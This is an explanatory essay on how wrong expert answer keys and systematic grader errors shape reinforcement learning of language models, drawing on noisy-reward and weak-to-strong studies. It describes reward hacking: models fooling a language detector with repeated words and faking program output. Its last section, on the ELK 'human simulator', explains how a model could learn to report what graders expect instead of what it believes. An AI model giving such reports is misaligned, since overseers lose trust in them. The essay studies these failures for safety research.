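The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each answer a number called its advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more frequent and those with a negative advantage less frequent. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, puts all groups on the same scale.

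Suppose the model answers the version of the antibiotic question in which five days is enough (T) but the key gives ten (X), and six of its eight answers are "five days". The two "ten days" answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each false answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and each true answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. With a correct key, the same answers would have advantages of the same size but the opposite sign.

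| "Ten days" answers out of eight | Advantage of each "ten days" (false) | Advantage of each "five days" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none given |

Training boosts the false answer most when it is rare and penalises the true answer most when it has almost disappeared. Once all eight answers are "ten days", the rewards are equal and learning stops. Correcting the key at that point would not help immediately, because all eight answers would score 0 and the model would have to produce "five days" by chance before training could reward it.

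Some versions of the method leave out the division. With two "ten days" answers, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25, which are smaller but push in the same directions.

### A wrong key needs answers that match it

If all eight answers are "five days", every reward is 0, no answer scores above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from the question but keeps its correct answer. As Yue and Vance pointed out, training with rewards can only select among answers the model already gives. This limits the harm from a wrong key as well as the benefit from a right one.

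This protection is limited. A model that gives the answer "ten days" 5% of the time will give it at least once in 34% of groups of eight. At 1%, the chance is 8% for one group but 55% over ten passes through the training set. The first answer to match the key then gets the largest boost in the table.

To test how much this matters, Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 maths problems with some of the keys replaced by wrong ones (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, 2026). In one set of runs the wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and in the other they were wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

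| Share of wrong keys | Keys the model hardly ever matches | Keys taken from the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong keys that the model never matched still reduced the accuracy gain from training, probably because they left fewer useful questions to train on. But even when 90% of keys were of this kind, training improved the model, whereas it made the model worse when 90% were wrong keys that the model did match. The difference was small at 50%, so the results don't show a constant gap between the two kinds.

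Experts' mistakes are probably closer to the second kind, since models learn from the same guidelines and textbooks as experts. But Yang and colleagues' test is harsher than an ordinary set of expert errors would be, because they chose matched keys that the model was certain to have given as answers.

### Random and systematic errors

The chance of a random grading error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, as when a tired grader presses the wrong button on one answer in five. A systematic error depends on the question or on something else about the answer, such as its wording, so a model can learn when it will occur. An error in a stored key is systematic because it recurs every time the question comes up.

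Random errors slow learning but usually leave its direction unchanged. If a grader wrongly rejects 20% of true answers and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, a true answer earns 0.8 on average and a false one 0.2. In general, the gap between them is

1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with these two rates. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learns more slowly as the gap between the rates shrinks, learns nothing when the gap is zero, and gets worse when it is negative.

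An average score gap can hide what happens on individual questions. Suppose 50 keys out of 1,000 are wrong and the grader makes no other mistakes. The gap between the scores of the true answer and the experts' wrong one is 1 on the other 950 questions and −1 on those 50. The average is 0.9, which looks safe, but every comparison between the two answers on those 50 questions favours the false one.

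In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied errors that look very similar within a group. They trained models to write short programs and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for every answer in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage. With reversals in up to 20% of groups, the main model, Qwen3 8B, finished within 1 percentage point of a model trained on correct results. At 30% it was about 2 points behind, and at 40% and above it did much worse. Because there were few runs, the true gap at 20% could have been nearly 3 points.

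The researchers drew the errors afresh each time, whereas a wrong key repeats the same error. If a question comes up ten times and 20% of groups are reversed, the model will get about eight correct lessons and two false ones, but with a wrong key all ten are false. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

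Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two types of error directly at ETH Zurich. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums with several decimal numbers. A program could check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to the grading and still measure true accuracy. The table shows how often a single attempt at a sum was right, measured on 500 new sums.

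| Grading during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: rejects half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Systematic: rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Systematic: rejects right answers that lack that bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% |
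| Systematic: accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The model stopped using the format that the grader rejected and then improved almost as usual. However, OLMo finished clearly lower in one of these runs and under some of the random errors. Systematic false positives did much more harm, causing accuracy either to level off too early or to fall almost to zero.

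The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, one grader accepted near misses on both sides of the true sum, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, especially with OLMo, probably because it taught the model to aim consistently too high or too low.

The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. When an answer began with "Certainly", the model mostly did the sum correctly. In answers containing "python", it imitated a computer program and invented the program's output, so rewarding these answers taught it to stop calculating. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantage that a perfect grader would have given to the answers containing each trigger. Common triggers led to collapse if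 this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before they did much damage.

In the most extreme case of false negatives, a grader rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected nearly every answer at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with strings of repeated English words. Both models then improved at the maths problems.

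In all of these cases, the model could avoid the false negatives by expressing a correct answer differently, but rewording doesn't help when the key is wrong. "Five days", "5 days" and the same advice in Chinese all contradict "ten days", and a grader that follows the key should reject every one of them. It would also reward "ten days", which is a false positive. The mild results for false negatives therefore probably do not extend to wrong keys, though Egashira and colleagues did not test them.

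Wrong keys also differ from the "python" case, in which a word that earned a reward on every question caused a collapse. A wrong key rewards a false answer to only one question, so a few unrelated wrong keys are unlikely to ruin a model. They can still train it to stop answering those questions correctly.

Consistency also mattered. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit the word, and training went almost normally. A judge model that reliably follows a wrong key makes the grading errors more consistent. In tests by Lee and colleagues, both GPT-4o and GPT-5 favoured false answers that matched a plausible false key, but GPT-5 did so far more consistently.

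Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect grader for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays, but they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. Developers can't do this when the experts are wrong, because they have no perfect grader.

### Training on keys that were really wrong

Some earlier research suggested that even wrong answer keys hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained a maths model on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and the model scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 "wrong" answers from that dataset and found that eight were right.

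GPT-5 Pro, a strong model, then listed every correct answer to each remaining problem, and a maths program and a judge model checked whether the supposedly wrong answer matched any of them. People inspected samples until they found no more mistakes in 100 cases. In total, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were removed. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. This left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

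A model trained on these keys was 9.0% less accurate on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate on two other groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training.

The wrong keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model being trained, so it often gave those answers anyway. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and training strengthened mistakes it was already making.

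Using random numbers as maths keys did even more harm, leaving the model less accurate than it was before training. This is surprising, because a random number will seldom match any answer, and the model learns nothing from a group without a match. One possible explanation is that the rare accidental matches get very large advantages. In these groups of 16 answers, a single match would have an advantage of +3.87.

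Zhu and Kang then looked at mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. The researchers took 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%), with one researcher proposing corrections and another checking them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small ones.

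These experiments used far more errors than most expert answer keys should contain. Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong keys in the maths data, and accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8% when all were wrong. A developer with a few wrong keys in every hundred might see only a slight fall in overall accuracy. The model could still get every affected question wrong, and if the test keys contain the same mistakes, those wrong answers will raise its score.

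### Why some studies found tolerance

Gupta and Joshi argue that the studies conflict mostly because they tested different kinds of error. Those that found tolerance to errors mostly reversed grades at random, while Zhu and Kang used specific wrong answers that the model already tended to give.

In the survey's most striking example of tolerance to wrong rewards, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. But on a maths problem with many possible wrong answers, reversing the grade rewards them all equally, whereas a wrong key rewards only one and so gives the model a particular false answer to learn.

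*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another part of the explanation. A training step adds together the changes calculated from many questions and applies the total to the whole model. Unrelated errors largely cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but errors with something in common accumulate.

One experiment gave the same answers different rewards and measured whether the resulting change to the model pointed in the right direction. A score of 1 means the same direction as with correct grades, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative score means the change points away from the correct one. When about 20% of grades were wrong at random, the score was 1.01 (the excess over 1 is estimation error). When the same share was wrong because the grader rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the score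 was 0.29. When that rule made about 31% of grades wrong, the score fell to −0.13.

The calculation for a single question leaves out the effect of the other questions in the batch. Wilson and colleagues found that, in typical batches, a question's own grades account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, they rewarded the model's most common answer to each question, which was wrong on 76 questions. The update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the model had learned something useful from the other questions.

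One wrong key may therefore do little harm in a single step. The "five days" answers have negative advantages, but correctly keyed questions about similar infections may push the model back towards the truth. Wilson and colleagues expect this protection to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until the errors accumulate. Experts' keys can easily share a misconception. If specialists prefer long courses out of caution, the keys for pneumonia, sinusitis and urinary infections may all specify courses that are too long, and their effects would add up. This pattern could also affect the model's answers to questions outside the training set.

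Even random errors can be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed rewards on 30% of questions. Another study in the survey found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed training length and left out a common limit on the size of each update, which may explain part of the drop.

### Why correcting for noise does not repair a wrong key

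If developers know how often a grader errs, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first, called backward correction, replaces each reward with

(reward − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. An accepted answer now gets a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same rewards a perfect grader would have given.

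The second method, forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. With the same grader, it gives accepted answers a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers −0.8. This keeps the average update pointing in the right direction without dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

Both methods assume that the error rates are the same for every question and answer. When the key is wrong, backward correction gives 1.29 to the false answer and −0.14 to the true one, while forward correction gives them 0.2 and −0.8. The false answer still gets the higher value under both methods because they correct for how often grades are wrong without identifying which ones are.

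Cai and colleagues did find that forward correction helped when correct answers were still more likely than wrong ones to be accepted. It raised average maths accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models when real grading software rejected some right answers because of their form. In a test where the rejection rate depended on the answer's format, average accuracy was 31.9% with correction and 17.6% without it. Even for the worst formats, however, the grader accepted 55% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, whereas a wrong key rejects every right answer.

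Zhu and Kang tested forward correction, supplied with the true error rate, on maths data in which half of the keys were wrong. They also tested four other modified training methods. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every group of benchmarks, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary training on correct keys. Forward correction also gave no consistent improvement on the human errors in the database examples.

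Yang and colleagues had more success by replacing suspicious keys during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent as training proceeds, it replaces the key. When half of the keys were wrong answers the model had given, the method raised average maths accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct.

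The method works because training on correctly keyed questions improves the model until its own answers are better than some of the keys. It therefore needs enough correct keys and a model that is more likely to give the right answer than the key's wrong one. Without these, a model's own answers can be a very poor substitute for a key. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model that learned only from its own majority answers came to answer "1" to nearly every maths problem. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

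On the antibiotic question, Online Label Refinement could correct the key if "five days" were already the model's most common answer and its share were still rising. If the model had learned "ten days" from the same guidelines as the experts, its most common answer would match the key, so the method would leave the key unchanged.

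## Which grader errors carry over to new questions

Most questions a model receives in use are new to it. A wrong answer key for one antibiotic question does limited harm if the model learns only that answer, but much more if it also changes the model's advice on infections that the graded questions didn't cover. Some grading errors clearly spread, such as Egashira and colleagues' reward for the word "python", which can appear in an answer to any question. It is less obvious how a mistake about a particular fact would affect answers to other questions.

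Yue and Vance studied mistakes of this kind in 814 training runs. Their students (the models in training) were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each run, a student answered 750 short factual questions from memory, and the researchers then tested it on about 750 others. They used the rewards described earlier, with half a point for "I don't know".

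One grader was an answer key, one was a judge model that was given the key, and one was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model that could answer the questions correctly. Five other judge models were about as small as the students and were given only the question and the student's answer. At their normal setting, these judges accepted many wrong answers, and a student trained with one hardly ever learned to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore required a judge to give an answer a higher probability of being correct before accepting it. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers.

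### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the student mostly memorised it for that one question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, so the student had learned which wrong answers its judge would accept. The difference was 3 points on new questions.

Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After the student's training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

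Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly. The researchers compared each trained student with its untrained version. The untrained version answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained student abstained. On a scale from 0 to 100, where "I don't know" scores 50, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained model. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the key scored 1.0 above, but both gains could be due to chance.

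Tracking individual questions gives a similar result. With the three knowledgeable graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some answers change even when the grader knows nothing that the student doesn't. After subtracting those changes, the graders' knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

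This is less surprising than it sounds, because learning the capital of one country doesn't help anyone name the capital of another. But a method for solving one problem can be reused on others, and in Yang and colleagues' maths experiments, training greatly improved accuracy on new problems. The finding therefore applies to isolated facts, and is little evidence about what happens when an expert teaches a way of reasoning.

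### Twelve verdicts about former states

Verdicts on a whole kind of question carried over much more. In one set of 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the Qwen3.5-9B judge, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The judge rated the rejected answers as probably correct, but at that setting it accepted only answers it gave more than a 98% chance of being correct. It gave "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic a 96% chance, for example.

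Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, but now it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187. It gave that answer for only about 1% of the 65 capitals of present-day states.

Strictness explains part of this loss. When the researchers added random rejections to an answer key until its students abstained equally often, Llama lost about half of the former capitals it had known. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they used graders with fixed lists of accepted and rejected answers and changed only those twelve verdicts. The table shows how many capitals of former states each student had known but no longer gave.

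| Grader | Rejected of the twelve | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| As lenient as the answer key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| As lenient as the answer key | 12 | 90% | not tested |

The jump from 5% to 90% is based on three runs with each grader, but the two graders' results did not overlap. The losses were 0%, 1% and 13% with the grader that accepted the twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% with the one that rejected them.

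A developer watching the usual figures would have had little warning. With the lenient grader, Llama abstained on 8% of new questions when the twelve answers were accepted and on 6% when they were rejected. Its score fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. The strict judges changed which known answers students withheld but left the total about the same, at 25.5 per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with equally strict random rejections.

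The students were also stricter than their judges. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to give 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A student can identify a question about a former state, but it has no access to the judge's probability for a particular answer, so it applied the rejection to nearly the whole category.

A jury of five judges didn't prevent the loss. When Yue and Vance set the jury to accept 35% of answers by majority vote, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and its students withheld 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. The judges came from different companies but mostly rejected the same correct answers. A more lenient jury rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train a student with it.

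The students had kept most of the knowledge. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused under the strict judges, and Qwen in 90%. Blocking those words doesn't always recover the right answers, though. On another set of questions, the answer key rejected more than a third of correct answers of all kinds because it listed only a few short forms of each. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those students were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

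The effect extended beyond former states. On 2,569 new questions, students of the strict judges withheld 83% of the answers Llama had been sure of to questions of the form "In what country is X?". The figure was 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

### What this suggests about a profession's blind spot

Yue and Vance put several kinds of error on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

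| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that the other judges accepted too | 26% |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A grader's error carries over to new questions if the student model can predict, from the question or its own answer, when the grader will make it. Errors that the judges shared carried over more than errors unique to one judge, mostly because the shared errors were predictable in this way.

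Experts' mistakes probably divide in a similar way. If one tired specialist writes the wrong length for one antibiotic course, the model will probably memorise that answer and apply it nowhere else. But if the whole profession wrongly prefers long courses, the model could apply that preference to infections for which no specialist graded an answer.

The experiment can't confirm this, because its graders were models and their blind spots came from a high threshold rather than a mistaken belief. It also rewarded "I don't know", so the students learned to withhold the truth. An answer key that lists "ten days" instead rewards a false answer, and the model might learn to confidently recommend long courses. None of the hand-built graders rewarded one consistent false belief across a category.

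The study also used simple questions and small student models. In 446 further runs with three even smaller models, blind spots still spread, but less strongly. The researchers tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, but trained no models on them because the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories. The training also penalised students for moving far from their original behaviour. Without that penalty, 22–94% of their answers to new questions changed, so the finding that single errors do not spread to new questions may not hold under other training methods.

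Even so, a developer could use the result as a check. Yue and Vance recommend grading the untrained model's most consistent answers and counting the rejections for each kind of question. If an expert panel rejects nearly all of these answers on one topic, either the model or the panel is systematically wrong about it, and it is worth finding out which before training starts.

### Using the student's own vote as the grader

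If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a student might not need a knowledgeable grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance tested this by asking each untrained student every training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Across six combinations of student and question set, this method scored 0.2 points below training with the real answer key, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students withheld only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. None of the 18 runs ended in constant refusal. The votes stayed fixed throughout training, which probably prevented the runaway agreement that led an earlier maths model to answer "1" to almost everything.

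The method failed for Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on these questions. Answers that 20 to 25 of its samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matching answers solved the problem, but the developer needs some correctly labelled questions to find out how many matches to require.

A student's own vote also can't correct a mistake the student makes consistently. Students trained by knowledgeable graders still scored higher than those trained on their own votes, by 2.0 points when Sonnet graded and by 3.1 points when the judge saw the answer key.

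### Students that surpass their supervisors

Students can also become more accurate than the source of their training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied whether people could still train models that knew more than their trainers, using a weak model in place of the people. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

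They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers also added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about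 25% to nearly 80%.

A student model can surpass its supervisor because it learned much of the subject in earlier training and uses the labels mainly to identify the task. But it can also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Large students often improved at first, then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's labels more closely, sometimes before finishing one pass through the examples.

Burns and colleagues tested which mistakes were harmful by comparing labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student averaged out random errors and became much more accurate than its labels, but it hardly improved on its supervisor when the errors followed a pattern it could reproduce perfectly. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each question so that the student could copy it. The recovered share fell from about 20% to almost zero, and was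 only about 5% even with the confidence term.

This last result is a reason for caution about expert grading. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but those supervisors were small models whose errors the students had not encountered in pretraining. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of expert writing, so they may reproduce an expert's mistakes much more easily. Burns and colleagues listed this difference among the reasons their results might be too optimistic.

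The experiments also differ from the grading described so far because the students copied labels instead of earning rewards. Copying can teach a student an answer it would never have given, which a reward can't do. So the results are better evidence of which patterns a model learns easily than of how much it would gain from expert rewards.

### Why accuracy does not settle a supervisor's value

Later work made the idea of a reproducible mistake more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed students that learn by a simple linear method and measured their errors as average squared distances from the truth. In their main case, a supervisor's error has two parts: *C*, which the student can copy, and *N*, which it has no way to represent. If *A* is the error the student would still make with perfect labels, then

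supervisor's error = *C* + *N*, and student's error = *A* + *C*.

The student therefore surpasses its supervisor when *N* is larger than *A*. For example, a student with *A* = 2 could learn from either of two supervisors, each with an error of 5. If the first supervisor's error is mostly of a kind the student can't copy (*C* = 1, *N* = 4), the student's error is 3. If the second supervisor's error is mostly of a kind the student can copy (*C* = 4, *N* = 1), the student's error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai give an example with the same supervisor and student errors.

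A careless specialist could be a better teacher than a careful one who consistently applies a wrong rule. Scattered arithmetic slips raise a specialist's error rate but are hard for a student to copy, whereas a simple rule such as "prefer the longer course" is easy to learn, even from a specialist who makes few other mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the student model is linear, which large language models are not. But practical studies of grading support a similar conclusion. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one far more accurate grader improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better models.

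Similarity between supervisor and student matters too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes, after allowing for agreement by chance. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. This suggests that human experts could teach a student something that another language model can't, provided the student hasn't already learned the experts' mistakes.

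Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. If judge models replaced experts, grading could therefore miss errors that the judge shares with the model being trained, instead of errors that experts share.

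### When students fail to improve

Several theoretical studies describe when a student model can make fewer errors than its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simplified network the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth can reduce the student's to a hundredth. With other training lengths or more complicated targets, the gain is smaller or disappears. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor should be accurate on new cases, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that training should stop before the student fits the supervisor's errors.

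Supervisors are less useful outside the cases they know. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a model that had learned from clear photographs to label images with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise or blur, and trained a student model on those labels. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. The researchers compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. When the student had several supervisors and learned how much to rely on each, it usually gave the most weight to the best one.

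A student model can fail to surpass its supervisor just because the supervisor was trained on a different mix of cases from the one it labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A supervisor may rely on the background and so misjudge the few animals in unusual places. In the paper's model, a student with enough labels always surpasses the supervisor if those unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage shrinks and can vanish even with unlimited labels.

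Medical specialists could have the same difficulty. Those who learned from severe hospital cases might grade questions from people at home with mild infections, who rarely become sick enough to need long courses of treatment. Collecting more answers from the same specialists would not necessarily correct the resulting advice.

Developers sometimes cannot recognise such mistakes without knowing the truth. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the supervisors' labels were identical but the truth differed. Training on the first supervisor's labels helped the student in one situation and harmed it in the other. No method could tell the two situations apart from the labels alone, however many there were. A limited number of labels known to be correct can settle the choice between candidate students, and the number needed depends on how many ways those students could still differ given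 the existing data.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small program on questions with known answers to predict, from a weak model's internal activity, whether that model's answer was correct. They then trained a larger model on only the answers the program rated most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge tests, the weak model was right 43.1% of the time and the larger model started at 73.8%. The larger model reached 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen answers from the weak model, 80.9% with the selected answers and 81.2% with correct answers.

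The program worked on new tests in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed. It also needs examples in which the supervisor is known to be wrong. Developers can't read a human expert's internal activity, so they would need another sign of when to trust the expert.

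## When a model learns to predict its grader

A model that scores well with expert graders may have learned what is true or what experts will accept. Both lead to the same answer on most questions, but they lead to different answers when the model has better evidence than the experts or uses the same evidence better. This might happen in the version of the antibiotic question where five days is enough.

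### The answer that earns the most

Suppose a model has combined the results of many small trials and is 80% sure that five days is enough. It has also read the guidelines, so it estimates a 70% chance that the answer key lists ten days, a 25% chance that it lists five days and a 5% chance that it lists some other length. An answer that matches the key earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns half a point, as in Yue and Vance's experiments.

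| Answer | Model's probability that it is true | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Five days" | 80% | 0.25 |
| "Ten days" | 20% at most | 0.70 |
| "I don't know" | not applicable | 0.50 |

The model's confidence that an answer is true doesn't affect the answer's score. If the model became 99% confident in "five days" but its prediction of the answer key stayed the same, "ten days" would still score highest. Even "I don't know" scores twice as high as the answer the model rates most likely to be true.

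Asking for a probability doesn't remove the incentive to predict the key. If the developer scores the model's stated probability for "five days" against the key, using one minus the Brier score, the model does best by stating 25%, its estimate of the chance that the key contains that answer. Stating 25% scores 0.81 on average, while stating 80%, its honest estimate that the answer is correct, scores 0.51.

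The incentive depends on the model's ability to predict which way the key will be wrong. Suppose instead that the key has a 30% chance of being wrong on every question, and that five and ten days are the only possible answers. The key then lists five days with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so the honest answer also scores highest.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model could learn to imitate human judgement instead of reporting what it knows. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan involves tampering that makes the camera show a false picture, the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast that picture correctly. A second part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as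 whether the diamond is still there.

People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge. It could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into human terms and reports that the diamond is gone, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera picture and reports that the diamond is safe.

If people make mistakes labeling the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, both reporters give the same answers throughout training, and the labels provide no reason to prefer either. A simulator of medical specialists would answer "ten days" because a specialist would conclude that from the guidelines, even if the model had worked out from the trials that five were enough.

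Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already contains the information and passing it on may be the most natural way to answer. But translation could also be harder than simulating a person, which requires only a model of human reasoning. To translate, the reporter would have to find the diamond in a description of the world that might be far more detailed than any human one. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, considers cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster. The 2021 report was a search for any plausible case in which training an honest reporter could fail, so it doesn't estimate how likely failure is.

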